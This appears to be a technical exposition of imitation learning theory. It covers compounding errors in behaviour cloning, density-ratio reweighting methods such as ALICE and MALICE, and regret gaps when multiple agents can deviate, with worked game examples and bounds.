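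Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which the loss does grow as H²ε. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning makes no errors on that example after a single demonstration. The example therefore shows how much loss a given error rate can cause, but it does not show whether cloning would produce that error rate.

More data won't remove the error if the learner's policy class is too simple, its sensors miss something the expert can see, or its training deliberately restricts it. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, a cloned policy almost never matches the expert's action exactly, and its error can grow exponentially with the horizon.

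The side-street learner behaves as if it had learned to repeat the previous action, a rule that fails only on the side street. Spencer and colleagues describe the same pattern in self-driving cars. A human driver who is braking usually keeps braking at the next moment, so in the recordings the previous action predicts the next one very well. A car that relies on this rule may brake once by mistake and then keep braking.

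In 2019, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine blamed this on the clone misidentifying the causes of the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues disagree, because the previous action is in the data and no cause is hidden. Cloning would therefore find the right rule if it had unlimited data from every situation and a sufficiently rich policy class. They attribute the failure to limited data or a limited policy class, made worse because the learner sees different states once it is in control. They accept that a cause missing from the data would do harm even with unlimited recordings.

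### Three regimes of difficulty

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and, if it can't, by the largest density ratio C between the learner's states and the expert's. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the policy class. They write T for the horizon.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Density ratio | Loss of behaviour cloning | What brings the loss down to order Hε |
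|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Any | Goes to 0 | Cloning is enough |
| Goldilocks | No | At most C | min(HCuε, H²ε) | A simulator and reweighted demonstrations |
| Hard | No | Infinite | Up to H²ε | Querying the expert |

Replacing the learner's error on its own states with its upper limit, Cε, turns the earlier bound εuH into HCuε. In the 100-step trip, the expert spends 0.1% of its time on the side street and the learner spends 9.9%, so C = 99. With u = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 100 × 99 × 1 × 0.001 = 9.9, only slightly lower than the 10 that H²ε gives without any assumption about coverage.

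Bounding the density ratio helps only if C is below H/u. For example, with H = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the bound is 1 when C = 5. At C = 50 it reaches 10, which equals H²ε, and for any larger ratio H²ε is the tighter bound.

This makes β-coverage a weak assumption for bounding a single learner's value gap. It guarantees only that C ≤ 1/β, and 1/β is at least |S|. In a problem with at least H/u states (50 in this example), substituting 1/β for C never improves on H²ε. The learner's actual density ratio can still be small, but β-coverage alone does not guarantee that.

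In the hard regime, the learner may enter states that no demonstration contains and has no way to find out how to recover. Spencer and colleagues argue that it must then query the expert, as DAgger does. They suspect that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice and that the need to query is comparatively rare, but they don't measure density ratios on real tasks.

### Reweighting the demonstrations

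For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). The simplest version weights each recorded state by its density ratio and trains the learner to minimise the weighted error. The weighted error equals the error on the learner's own states, which determines its loss.

ALICE can't compute the weights in advance because they depend on the policy it is still learning. If each step has its own policy, ALICE can train the policies in order. For step h, it runs the policies for steps 1 to h−1 in the simulator, records the states they reach at step h, computes the weights and trains the new policy. If all steps share one policy, it alternates between running the current policy and retraining on the losses collected so far.

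Suppose the learner on the 100-step trip must choose between two imperfect policies. Policy A is the one that stays on the side street. Policy B always leaves the side street, but takes a wrong turn into it on 0.2% of its main-road steps. Behaviour cloning compares their errors on the expert's states, about 0.001 for A and 0.002 for B, and picks A, which loses 9.8. When ALICE weights the errors by the states that A visits, they are 0.099 for A and 0.0018 for B, so it switches to B, which loses about 0.2. When it weights them by the states that B visits, they are 0.003 for A and 0.002 for B, so it stays with B.

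If the weighted error is at most ε and errors in the estimated weights add at most γ, the loss is at most Hu(ε + γ). This bound no longer includes the factor C, but the method still depends on coverage, since no weight can make up for a state with no recordings. A large C also means that a few recordings carry most of the weight. The bound doesn't reflect this problem because it assumes unlimited data. In practice, the paper suggests raising the estimated weights to a power between 0 and 1 to keep them from becoming extreme. Tang and colleagues later adapted the reweighting to games under the name MALICE.

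Another version of ALICE compares the states that follow the learner's and the expert's actions, rather than the actions themselves. It needs no bound on the density ratio, but it assumes that the learner can recover in a single step from any distribution of states. In a problem from the paper's appendix where recovery takes k steps, both cloning and ALICE can lose on the order of H²ε, while DAgger loses on the order of kHε.

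The experiments in the paper don't test whether ALICE works. Spencer and colleagues trained behaviour cloning on 25 expert episodes in standard control tasks and found that it already came close to the expert in most of them. They report average rewards over seven random seeds, including these:

| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Hopper | 3554 ± 216 | 3258 ± 396 |
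| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 |
| HalfCheetah | 4487 ± 164 | 4605 ± 143 |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 |

They report no scores for ALICE, arguing that it starts from cloning, which leaves it almost nothing to improve. They conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and can't show whether a method prevents compounding errors. When they gave the clone its previous action as an extra input, its average reward on Walker2d fell from 5349 to 4451. This fits their account of the braking car, although results varied widely between runs. They ask for benchmarks in which the learner can't represent the expert exactly but the expert still covers the states the learner needs.

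### Imitating values instead of actions

Since Foster and colleagues showed that querying the expert need not improve the dependence on the horizon, researchers have looked for other benefits of querying. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study learners that can't represent the expert's policy but can represent its value function, Q^E(s, a). The value function can be much easier to represent. For example, an expert may choose between equally good routes according to some complicated habit, but a learner can earn the same reward without reproducing that habit.

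Demonstrations alone are provably not enough for such a learner. In one family of problems, an episode has only two decisions, the expert is optimal, and the learner knows that the expert's value function is one of two candidates. Any offline algorithm still needs on the order of |S|/α demonstrations to come within α of the expert's value, where |S| is the number of states. The learner must still see the states one by one.

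A stronger result applies to algorithms that choose actions only by their estimated values, and a driving example shows how it can arise. From the depot, a driver can take a bridge or a tunnel, and the correct turn at the far end earns a reward of 1. The correct turn after the bridge is known, but the correct turn after the tunnel could be left or right, so the two candidate value functions differ only at the tunnel exit. Both routes are worth 1 to an expert who knows the turns, and this expert always takes the bridge. A learner that chooses by value finds the routes tied and picks each half the time. It has no demonstration to follow at the tunnel exit, so in at least one of the two cases it turns the wrong way there at least half the time. Its expected loss in that case is at least ¼, however many demonstrations it has. Behaviour cloning loses nothing here, because it copies the expert's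 choice of the bridge and never reaches the tunnel exit.

An expert that explores removes the problem. If it took the tunnel on one trip in ten, it would still be optimal, and the recordings would show which way to turn. Viano and colleagues prove this in general for SPOIL, an offline value-based algorithm from 2025. They assume the expert is optimal and that no policy the algorithm might output has a density ratio above C at any step. The number of demonstrations that suffices then grows with C⁴, or with C² if every average of two candidate value functions is also a candidate. A learner that tosses a coin at the depot reaches the tunnel exit five times as often as this expert, so C = 5 and these factors are 625 and 25. Viano and colleagues do not consider such coverage easy to achieve in practice.

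An algorithm called OVI queries the expert in the states the learner reaches. It needs no coverage assumption, and the number of queries depends on the size of the class of value functions instead of the class of policies. In four simulated control tasks, learners with networks between 2 and 64 units wide were trained to imitate an expert whose network was 64 units wide. Behaviour cloning and DAgger both did well when the learner's network was as wide as the expert's, but got worse as it shrank. OVI still performed well at a width of 2 units.

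## Why unvisited states matter once agents can deviate

A state missing from the demonstrations rarely hurts the performance of a single learner, because the learner reaches that state about as rarely as the expert did. In a game, however, another agent can deliberately move play into that state.

A guard and an intruder play a game at a warehouse with two rooms, one of which holds the goods. At step 1, the intruder decides whether to break in. After a break-in, the guard locks one room at step 2, and the intruder spends the remaining H − 2 steps in the other. Each step in the room with the goods earns the intruder 1 and costs the guard 1, and every other step is worth 0 to both. The expert guard knows where the goods are and always locks that room, so breaking in earns nothing and the expert intruder stays out. Neither player can gain by deviating alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

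Suppose first that the expert intruder breaks in once in a million episodes (q = 10⁻⁶). This is still an equilibrium, because a failed break-in doesn't lower the intruder's payoff. With probability (1 − q)^N ≈ 0.9, a dataset of N = 10⁵ episodes contains no break-in, and the learner's guard has to guess which room to lock. With H = 100, the guard loses 98 if the guess is wrong. If the guard tosses a coin and the intruder follows the expert's policy, the expected loss is about 0.00004 per episode. But an intruder who deviates can break in every episode, which raises the expected loss to about 44.

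More data would help here, since three million episodes include at least one break-in with probability 0.95. But if the expert intruder never breaks in, no number of demonstrations is enough.

### From a deviation to an unavoidable gap

The general argument has four steps, and each can be checked in the warehouse.

The next state depends on the joint action, so one agent's deviation can take all the agents to states the expert never visited. This can't happen in games where actions don't affect later states. Every policy in those games visits the same states as the expert, so a learner that copies the expert in all of those states has copied it completely.

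The profit from a deviation depends on what the other agents do in the new states. A break-in earns 98 if the guard locks the wrong room and 0 if the guard locks the right one.

When an agent deviates into a state that the demonstrations never visit, they don't show what the other agents would do there. An equilibrium can make this worse, because the response that deters a deviation may never be needed. For example, if demonstrations of an expert guard contain no break-ins, that suggests the guard would respond well to one, but it doesn't show which room the guard would lock.

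Therefore, no method working from a fixed dataset can guarantee a small regret gap in every game. Take two warehouses that are identical except that the goods are on the left in one and on the right in the other. The expert intruder stays out of both, so the demonstrations are the same, and any learner must produce the same policy for both. If its guard locks the left room with probability p, the intruder earns 98(1 − p) by breaking into the first warehouse and 98p by breaking into the second, and at least one of these is 49 or more. The learner can't avoid this by also changing the intruder's policy, because the two players' possible gains from switching still add up to at least 49 in one of the warehouses.

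### The difference that demonstrations cannot control

Tang and colleagues locate the problem by splitting the profit from a deviation into three differences. For a learner π, an expert π_E and a deviation φ_i by agent i,

J_i(π, φ_i) − J_i(π) = [J_i(π, φ_i) − J_i(π_E, φ_i)] + [J_i(π_E, φ_i) − J_i(π_E)] + [J_i(π_E) − J_i(π)].

The identity only adds and subtracts the same two values, but each bracket has its own meaning.

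| Difference | What it measures | Effect of more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| J_i(π, φ_i) − J_i(π_E, φ_i) | How much more the deviator earns against the learner than against the expert | None, if the deviation leads only to states the expert never visits |
| J_i(π_E, φ_i) − J_i(π_E) | The profit from the same deviation against the expert | None, but it is never positive if the expert is in equilibrium |
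| J_i(π_E) − J_i(π) | What agent i loses when everyone obeys the learner | Shrinks as the learner copies the expert better |

The profit against the expert is at most R(π_E), the expert's regret, and agent i's loss under obedience is at most the value gap. Taking the maximum over agents and deviations therefore gives

R(π) − R(π_E) ≤ max_{i, φ_i} [J_i(π, φ_i) − J_i(π_E, φ_i)] + value gap.

The value gap can be small while the regret gap is large because of the deviator's extra earnings against the learner. In the warehouse, when the guard tosses a coin and the intruder always breaks in, these extra earnings are 49 and the other two differences are 0.

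The performance difference lemma shows where the extra earnings come from. Apply it to the learner and the expert with the same deviation φ_i added to both:

J_i(π, φ_i) − J_i(π_E, φ_i) = Σ_h E[ A_{i,h}^{E,φ_i}(s, a) ],

where s is a state the agents reach at step h when agent i deviates from the learner's recommendations, a is the joint action they take there, and A_{i,h}^{E,φ_i} is the advantage over the expert's policy with the same deviation. In any state where the learner copies the expert exactly, the average advantage is zero. If the learner is perfect on every state the expert visits, the whole sum comes from states the expert doesn't visit.

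The earlier bound εuH also applies to this difference if ε is the learner's error on the states reached under the deviation. The learner can't measure that error in states the expert never visited, even with a simulator.

### Why the problem disappears with one agent

For a single agent, the regret gap equals the value gap because the agent's best deviation is to follow the optimal policy regardless of the recommendations. This gives the same return whether the recommendations come from the expert or the learner, so that return cancels out of the regret gap and leaves only the value gap.

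The intruder can also ignore every recommendation it receives, while the guard still follows the learner's. The guard is part of the intruder's environment, so replacing the expert guard with the learner's guard changes the reward the intruder gets from breaking in. In a single-agent problem, the transition rule and the reward stay the same when the learner replaces the expert.

The equality depends on the agent being free to switch to any policy. If a driver must always obey the app, there are no deviations to benefit from, so the regret is zero even for a bad app that makes every trip longer.

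### A perfect copy with large regret

Tang and colleagues prove that even a perfect copy of the expert's visible behaviour can leave a regret gap that grows linearly with the horizon. In their example, two agents receive the same reward, and each has three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃. The agents start in s₀, and their actions matter only in s₀ and s₁.

From s₀, the pair (a₁, a₁) leads to s₂ and then along a path of even-numbered states with no reward. If agent 1 plays a₂ instead, the agents reach s₁. From s₁, the pair (a₂, a₁) leads to s₃ and then along a path of odd-numbered states, each with reward 1. In s₁, the expert recommends (a₃, a₃), which leads back to the unrewarded path even if either agent alone deviates. The expert recommends (a₁, a₁) in s₀, so it never visits s₁. The learner recommends (a₁, a₁) in both s₀ and s₁.

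| Who recommends | What agent 1 does | States visited | Total reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Obeys | s₀, s₂, s₄, … | 0 |
| Learner | Obeys | s₀, s₂, s₄, … | 0 |
| Expert | Always plays a₂ | s₀, s₁, s₄, … | 0 |
| Learner | Always plays a₂ | s₀, s₁, s₃, s₅, … | H − 2 |

When both agents follow their recommendations, the learner and the expert take every action in every state equally often, so the value gap is zero under any reward function. The expert policy is a correlated equilibrium because reaching s₃ from s₁ would require both agents to deviate from a₃. The learner already assigns a₁ to agent 2 there, so agent 1 can reach s₃ by deviating alone. The regret gap is H − 2, or 98 in a 100-step game.

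The learner would get a perfect score from any method that measures only how often it takes each action in each state. This includes inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a simulator to search for a policy that earns as much as the expert under every candidate reward function. Such methods can prevent errors from compounding for a single learner, but here they have nothing to correct because the learner already matches the expert on this measure.

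The usual placeholder for unrecorded states, uniformly random recommendations, does better than this learner, but its regret is still linear in H. With this placeholder in s₁, agent 2 plays a₁ a third of the time, and agent 1 gains (H − 2)/3 by always playing a₂, which is about 33 for H = 100.

### Three objections to the example

As stated, the theorem shows only that a bad learner exists, not that every learner must fail. A learner that happened to recommend (a₃, a₃) in s₁ would have no regret. Tang and colleagues address this gap by remarking that even unlimited demonstrations don't reveal what the expert would do in unvisited states.

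Relabeling agent 2's actions gives a short proof of that remark. Three versions of the game differ only in whether a₁, a₂ or a₃ is the action agent 2 must take in s₁ to reach the rewarded path. An expert that avoids this action produces the same demonstrations in all three versions. Whatever the learner recommends to agent 2 in s₁, in at least one version it chooses this action at least a third of the time, and agent 1 can then gain at least (H − 2)/3.

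This proof fails if the learner knows the transition rule, as in the second objection. The learner could then see which pairs in s₁ let a lone deviator reach the odd-numbered states, and choose a pair that doesn't. The deviator would soon return to the demonstrated path, so deviating could change the reward at only one step.

The third objection is that the game is cooperative. Agent 1's deviation earns 98 for both agents, so the learner is formally far from equilibrium, but the deviation benefits both agents. A designer worried about selfish drivers or attackers needs an example in which one agent's deviation hurts another.

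*Learning Equilibria from Data*, by Freihaut and colleagues, answers all three objections. It proves that a learner without access to the expert can't guarantee a small Nash gap in zero-sum games, where exploitation does harm, even if the learner knows the transition rule exactly.

The pair of warehouses shows why knowing the transitions isn't enough. The learner may know that locking either room sends an intruder to the other, but it still doesn't know where the goods are, because an imitation learner never sees the reward. If it knew the rewards too, it could work out the guard's best choice without an expert.

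Tang and colleagues conclude that some coverage assumption is necessary if the learner cannot query the expert. Their argument supports this for states that a deviation can reach and where the other agents' behaviour affects how profitable the deviation is. β-coverage also requires demonstrations of states that no deviation reaches, which the argument does not justify.

### When exact matching is enough

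The learner in the cooperative game matched every state-action frequency and still failed. Bergerault and colleagues study when matching does work, in the ideal case of no statistical error, with discounted rewards and expert policies that form a Nash equilibrium.

Let μ(s) be the discounted frequency of state s and ρ(s, a) the frequency of taking joint action a there. The state frequency is the sum of ρ(s, a) over all actions, so in any state with μ(s) > 0 the frequencies determine the policy:

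π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / μ(s).

Two policies with the same state-action frequencies visit the same states and behave identically in them. If the expert visits every state with positive probability, a learner that matches these frequencies has the same policy as the expert, and its Nash gap is zero. This holds however small the visit probabilities are, so no minimum β is needed.

Full support rules out a gap only if the learner matches the expert's state-action frequencies exactly. It doesn't by itself limit the harm from a tiny error. In the example where the intruder breaks in once in a million episodes, the exact frequencies show which room the expert guard locks. (The room with the goods remains unvisited, but nobody has a choice to make there.) A learner whose guard always locks the wrong room differs from the expert only in those rare episodes. Its state-action frequencies, averaged over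 the steps, therefore differ from the expert's by only about two parts in a million in total, but an intruder who deviates gains 98.

Without full support over states, even matching the expert perfectly gives no useful bound on the learner's Nash gap. Bergerault and colleagues show this by adapting Tang and colleagues' game to discounted rewards, and obtain a Nash gap of 1/(1−γ) − 1. However, their version also gives a reward of 1 in s₁, so agent 1 can gain γ by deviating from the expert's policy, and the expert is not exactly in equilibrium. With Tang and colleagues' original rewards, the expert is exactly in equilibrium and the conclusion still holds, because the learner's Nash gap is γ²/(1−γ), which is about 98 for γ = 0.99.

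Matching only the state frequencies is not enough either, even if the expert visits every state. This matters when recordings show where the agents went but not what they did. In Bergerault and colleagues' example, two players with a common reward move among three states and start in each with equal probability. Under the expert policy, both players choose the same action and earn 2/3 per step on average. Under the learned policy, they choose different actions and earn −1 at every step. The players spend a third of their time in each state under both policies. A player who switches to the expert's action restores the expert's behaviour, so the Nash gap is at least (5/3)/(1−γ), or about 167 for γ = 0.99.

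That example shows that state frequencies may not reveal the actions that earn the reward, which would be a problem even if no player deviated. Players who obey the learner lose the same (5/3)/(1−γ), so the value gap is just as large. A small change to Tang and colleagues' game isolates the strategic problem. Suppose one episode in ten starts in s₁. The expert's pair (a₃, a₃) and the learner's pair (a₁, a₁) both lead from there to s₄, so the two policies still visit each state with the same frequency. Since rewards depend only on the state, the value gap is zero. But agent 1 can still deviate as before and gain H − 2 in every episode that starts in s₀. The learner could have learned how to prevent this from a recording of the expert's actions in s₁.

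### Games in which nobody has a reason to leave the path

The argument assumes that an agent's best choice depends on what the others would do. Sometimes it doesn't. In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to anything the others might do. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if the expert is in such an equilibrium, the learner's Nash gap is at most

2nε / (1−γ)²,

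where n is the number of players and ε is the largest error of any one player's policy on the expert's states, measured without the factor ½. The bound contains no density ratio and needs no coverage.

When ε = 0, a player facing the learner can do no better than follow its own part of the expert's policy. If everyone else copies the expert on the demonstrated states, following that policy keeps the player in those states. Leaving those states might cause the others to make mistakes, but the player cannot profit from them.

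With two players, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40, compared with a largest possible gap of 200. The bound is a modest guarantee, but it goes to zero as the copying improves, while the regret in the warehouse does not. Staying out of the warehouse isn't a dominant strategy, because breaking in is better whenever the guard locks the wrong room. Likewise, a driver has no dominant strategy when the best route depends on the traffic.

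Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound to games in which a player's best response may change with the others' policies. They define δ(ε) as a limit on how far the best response can move from the expert's policy, measured on the expert's states, when the others' error there is at most ε. The numerator then becomes 2nε + δ(ε). For the bound to vanish with the error, δ(ε) must also go to zero, which means a player's best response must stay close to the expert's policy on those states when the others copy the expert almost perfectly. They show that this can fail even when the expert visits every state. In one of their games, an arbitrarily small error in a rarely visited state changes a player's best response completely.

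## What full coverage guarantees and what it costs

β-coverage guarantees that every deviation leads to states for which the expert supplies some demonstrations, though possibly few. Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap of a cloned policy is then at most of order εuH/β. Here ε is the learner's error on the expert's own states and u is the recoverability constant.

### From cloning error to regret gap

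The regret gap is at most the value gap plus J_i(π, φ_i) − J_i(π_E, φ_i), which is how much better the deviator does against the learner than against the expert. It is therefore enough to bound both terms.

Suppose agent i applies the deviation φ_i to the learner's recommendations, and let d^{π,φ_i} be the resulting state distribution. Since no density ratio exceeds 1/β,

E_{s∼d^{π,φ_i}}[ TV(π_E(· | s), π(· | s)) ] ≤ (1/β) · E_{s∼d^{π_E}}[ TV(π_E(· | s), π(· | s)) ] ≤ ε/β.

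This inequality compares recommendations, but rewards depend on what the agents do after the deviation. The deviator applies the same rule φ_i to the learner's recommendations and to the expert's, and applying one rule to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them. The distributions of joint actions under the deviation therefore also differ by at most ε/β on average.

The earlier bound εuH, with its extra factor of 2 for experts who randomise, now applies with ε/β in place of ε:

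|J_i(π, φ_i) − J_i(π_E, φ_i)| ≤ 2uH · ε/β.

Obeying every recommendation counts as a deviation too, namely the one that changes nothing, so the same inequality bounds the value gap. Adding the two bounds gives

R(π) − R(π_E) ≤ 4εuH/β.

With rewards between −1 and 1, the regret gap can't exceed 2H, so this guarantee is informative only if ε is below β/(2u). For β = 0.01 and u = 12, this means the learner must differ from the expert on less than about 0.04% of the expert's steps. Because β is at most 1/|S|, in a game with a million states and the same u, the error rate must be below one in 24 million. Tang and colleagues call the guarantee relatively weak because 1/β can grow exponentially with the horizon.

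### A game with a gap of this order

To show that the bound is tight, Tang and colleagues modify their cooperative game from the previous section. As before, the agents start in s₀ and reach the rewarded path only by playing (a₂, a₁) in s₁. The path now gives a reward of 1 per step for only ⌊u⌋ − 2 steps (⌊u⌋ is u rounded down), so every advantage stays below u.

The expert now visits s₁ as well. It sends the agents there with probability 2β and otherwise sends them along the unrewarded path. In s₁ it recommends (a₂, a₁) half the time, which gives it some visits to the rewarded path, and (a₃, a₃) the other half. The learner copies all of this, except that in s₁ it replaces (a₃, a₃) by (a₁, a₁) with probability εH/(2β). The two policies differ only in s₁, which makes up a fraction 2β/H of the expert's steps, so the cloning error is

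(2β/H) · εH/(2β) = ε.

When both agents obey, the replacement does not reduce their reward, because (a₁, a₁) and (a₃, a₃) both lead to the unrewarded path. But agent 1 can now turn each recommended (a₁, a₁) into (a₂, a₁) by deviating alone, and can also play a₂ in s₀ to ensure that they reach s₁.

With H = 100, u = 12 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the rewarded path is worth 10.

| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
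| Probability that the expert visits s₁ | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the learner recommends (a₁, a₁) in s₁ | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Average reward if both agents obey (expert or learner) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average reward of the best deviation from the expert | 5 | 5 |
| Average reward of the best deviation from the learner | 10 | 5.5 |
| Expert's regret | 4.9 | 4 |
| Learner's regret | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| Regret gap | 5 | 0.5 |

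Both learners have the same cloning error and a value gap of zero. Making s₁ ten times as common cuts the regret gap to a tenth, because the same average error allows only a tenth as many mistakes in s₁. At β = 0.01 the learner has already replaced every (a₃, a₃), so the example has reached its limit.

The expert in this game is far from equilibrium, with a regret of 4.9. The theorem allows this because it concerns the difference between two regrets, but the example leaves open whether demonstrations of an equilibrium are safer. In the game by Bergerault and colleagues where a tiny error overturns a best response, the expert policies form a Nash equilibrium and visit every state. Rewards are discounted, and a long chain of states delays arrival at a final state. There, player 1 loses 1 per step against the expert's player 2, but gains 1 per step if the learner's player 2 chooses the other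 action. For γ = 0.99, a chain of 986 states keeps the cloning error below 0.01, even though the learner's player 2 is always wrong in the final state.

### The missing factor of H

Tang and colleagues' lower-bound game meets the minimum of β only at single steps, not under their definition, which averages over steps. The averaged probability of s₁ is 2β/H, or 0.0002 in the example with β = 0.01. States on the rewarded path are even rarer, because the expert reaches them in only half of the episodes that pass through s₁.

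Let b be the coverage constant that the averaged definition actually gives. The rarest states have probability β at a single step, so b = β/H, and substituting β = bH into the regret gap gives

(εH / 2β)(⌊u⌋ − 2) = (ε / 2b)(⌊u⌋ − 2).

In terms of the averaged constant b, the gap in the example is therefore of order εu/b, without the factor H. For b = 0.0001 the gap is still 5, but the upper bound εuH/b is 1,200 before multiplying by its constant of 4. The bound is so much larger because its proof allows for a density ratio of 1/b = 10,000, while the ratio at s₁ is only 50. A deviator can exploit s₁ only once per episode, so it spends 1/H of its time there, compared with 2β/H for the expert.

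The mismatch goes away if coverage means that, at every step, the expert has probability at least β of being in each state that some policy could reach at that step. The change of distribution then works separately at each step, the upper bound is unchanged, and the example satisfies the assumption.

Another game shows that the factor H can also appear under the averaged definition. An intruder is either at a gate or away from it, and at each step chooses where to be at the next one. Whenever the intruder is at the gate, a guard must fasten one of two locks. Both players get 0 if the guard picks the right lock; otherwise the intruder gets 1 and the guard gets −1. The expert guard always picks the right lock. The expert intruder starts at the gate with probability β and chooses it with probability β at every later step. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium because the intruder gets 0 wherever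 it goes against the expert guard. The game has only two states, and the averaged probability of the gate is exactly β (for β up to ½).

Let the learner's guard pick the wrong lock with probability ε/β, and let its intruder copy the expert's exactly. The cloning error is β · ε/β = ε. An intruder who deviates can return to the gate at every step, and gains

(ε/β)(1 − β)(H − 1)

compared with obeying. For H = 100, β = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁴, that is 0.98. In this game u = 1 + β, so εuH/β is 1.01, almost the same. The factor H/β is therefore real when a deviator can return to the rare state again and again, and an equilibrium expert does not remove it. This game has u close to 1, so it does not test how the gap grows with u.

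### Why practice in the environment does not help

Inverse reinforcement learning lets the learner practise acting during training. J-IRL, the joint version that Tang and colleagues analyse, alternates between finding a reward function under which the expert earns more than the learner and training the joint policy to do better under that function. A training error of ε then leads to a value gap of order εH, whereas the general bound for cloning is of order εH². For the regret gap, Tang and colleagues prove the same bound, of order εuH/β, for both methods.

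The error ε of J-IRL is the largest difference in average reward per step between expert and learner, over all candidate reward functions. Suppose the candidates include every function with values between −1 and 1. The function that exposes the largest difference assigns +1 to each state-action pair that the expert visits more often than the learner does, and −1 to the others. The error is therefore

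Σ_{s,a} |ρ_E(s, a) − ρ(s, a)| ≤ ε,

where ρ_E and ρ are the average frequencies with which expert and learner take joint action a in state s. A frequency is the product of a state's probability and the policy's action probability, so the triangle inequality gives

Σ_s d^{π_E}(s) Σ_a |π_E(a | s) − π(a | s)| ≤ Σ_{s,a} |ρ_E(s, a) − ρ(s, a)| + Σ_s |d^{π_E}(s) − d^π(s)|.

The last sum is also at most ε, because summing over the actions in a state can only cancel differences. The left-hand side is twice the cloning error, so the cloning error is at most ε and the earlier theorem applies.

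The cooperative game shows that the analysis's pessimism is justified. With β still at 0.01, if the learner recommends (a₁, a₁) in s₁ with probability 0.25, its J-IRL error is 10⁻⁴. So under any reward function with values between −1 and 1, obedient agents earn within 0.01 of what they would earn under the expert over the whole episode. The regret gap is 2.5, which is 250 times that 0.01 bound.

This weakness doesn't show up in training because both agents obey there, and obedient agents rarely reach s₁. The assumption that every reward function is a candidate also matters, because if the true reward were the only candidate, even the learner with a regret gap of 5 would have an error of exactly zero, since it gets the same reward as the expert when everyone obeys.

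### Weighting demonstrations by possible deviations

A simulator can do more if agents also deviate in it. MALICE (Multi-agent Aggregation of Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) is Tang and colleagues' extension of ALICE, the single-learner method that reweights demonstrations by density ratios. It weights each demonstrated state by how often the agents would visit it if one of them deviated, and it trains against the deviation for which the weighted error is largest. Let π̂ be the current policy, which determines the weights, and let π be the policy being trained. The loss is

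ℓ(π; π̂) = max_i max_{φ_i} E_{s∼d^{π_E}}[ (d^{π̂,φ_i}(s) / d^{π_E}(s)) · TV(π_E(· | s), π(· | s)) ].

In each round, MALICE runs the current policy in the simulator once for each agent and allowed deviation, and records the states. It then computes the density ratios and the resulting loss, and updates the policy with a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. For example, it can choose the policy with the smallest total loss over all rounds so far. Such algorithms work here because each weighted error is convex in π, so their maximum is too.

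If the learner can represent the expert's policy, that policy has zero loss in every round. The average of ℓ(π_n; π_n) over the rounds therefore approaches zero, and at least one of the trained policies has a small error under the weights it generates. MALICE uses validation data to pick its final policy.

Suppose this policy satisfies ℓ(π; π) ≤ ε. The expert's state distribution cancels from the weighted average, which leaves the error on the states that the agents reach under the deviation:

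E_{s∼d^{π,φ_i}}[ TV(π_E(· | s), π(· | s)) ] ≤ ε for every i and every φ_i.

The rest of the proof is the same as for cloning, but with ε in place of ε/β, so the regret gap is at most of order εuH.

Tang and colleagues also give a matching lower bound, using a single-agent problem in which only one decision matters. One action leads to a reward of 1 per step for ⌊u⌋ − 1 steps, and the other leads to no reward. The learner's probability of choosing the unrewarded action is εH higher than the expert's. For H = 100, u = 12 and ε = 10⁻⁴, that difference is one percentage point, and the loss in expected reward is 0.11, compared with εuH = 0.12.

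### The factor 1/β in the weighted error

The bounds for cloning and MALICE use the same letter for two different errors. In the cooperative game with β = 0.01, the learner with a regret gap of 5 has a cloning error of 0.0001. A deviator can make the agents visit s₁ in every episode instead of in 2% of them, so the weight on s₁ is 50 and the MALICE error is 0.005. Ignoring constants, the cloning bound is 12 and the MALICE bound is 6. Both bounds apply to the same policy, but the MALICE error already includes most of the factor 1/β that appears separately in the cloning bound.

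The weighted error is still the better training objective when the learner has to choose between mistakes. Suppose its policy class contains only two policies. Policy A is the learner with the gap of 5. Policy B copies the expert perfectly in s₀ and s₁, but on the unrewarded path it picks a different action from the expert in 2% of cases, at one step where actions have no effect.

| | Cloning error | MALICE error | Regret gap |
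|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 5 |
| Policy B | 0.000196 | 0.0002 | 0 |

Cloning selects A and MALICE selects B.

This advantage disappears, however, if the learner can choose its recommendations separately in every state. A clone that minimises the measured error in each state also minimises every weighted sum of those errors, and therefore the largest such sum, so MALICE cannot improve on it. As with ALICE for a single learner, reweighting is useful mainly when the policy class forces the learner to accept errors in some states.

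### How many demonstrations the weights require

Tang and colleagues assume that training achieves a given error ε but do not calculate how many demonstrations this takes. Freihaut and colleagues make this objection in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, where their comparison of algorithms lists the amount of expert data for MALICE as "not specified". A short variance calculation gives an idea of how many demonstrations are needed.

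Take N independent recorded states, for example one random step from each of N episodes. Fix a policy and a deviation, and suppose the learner's error in a recorded state can be observed as a number e(s) between 0 and 1. The estimate of the weighted error is the average of w(s)e(s), where w(s) is the density ratio. The weights are at most 1/β, and their average under the expert's distribution is 1, because

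E_{s∼d^{π_E}}[w(s)] = Σ_s d^{π_E}(s) · d^{π,φ_i}(s)/d^{π_E}(s) = Σ_s d^{π,φ_i}(s) = 1.

The variance of a single term is therefore at most

E[w(s)² e(s)²] ≤ (1/β) · E[w(s)] = 1/β.

Averaging N terms reduces the standard error to at most √(1/(βN)). To bring it down to ε, we need

N = 1/(βε²).

For β = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, that is a million recorded states. Without weights, the variance is at most 1, so 10,000 would be enough.

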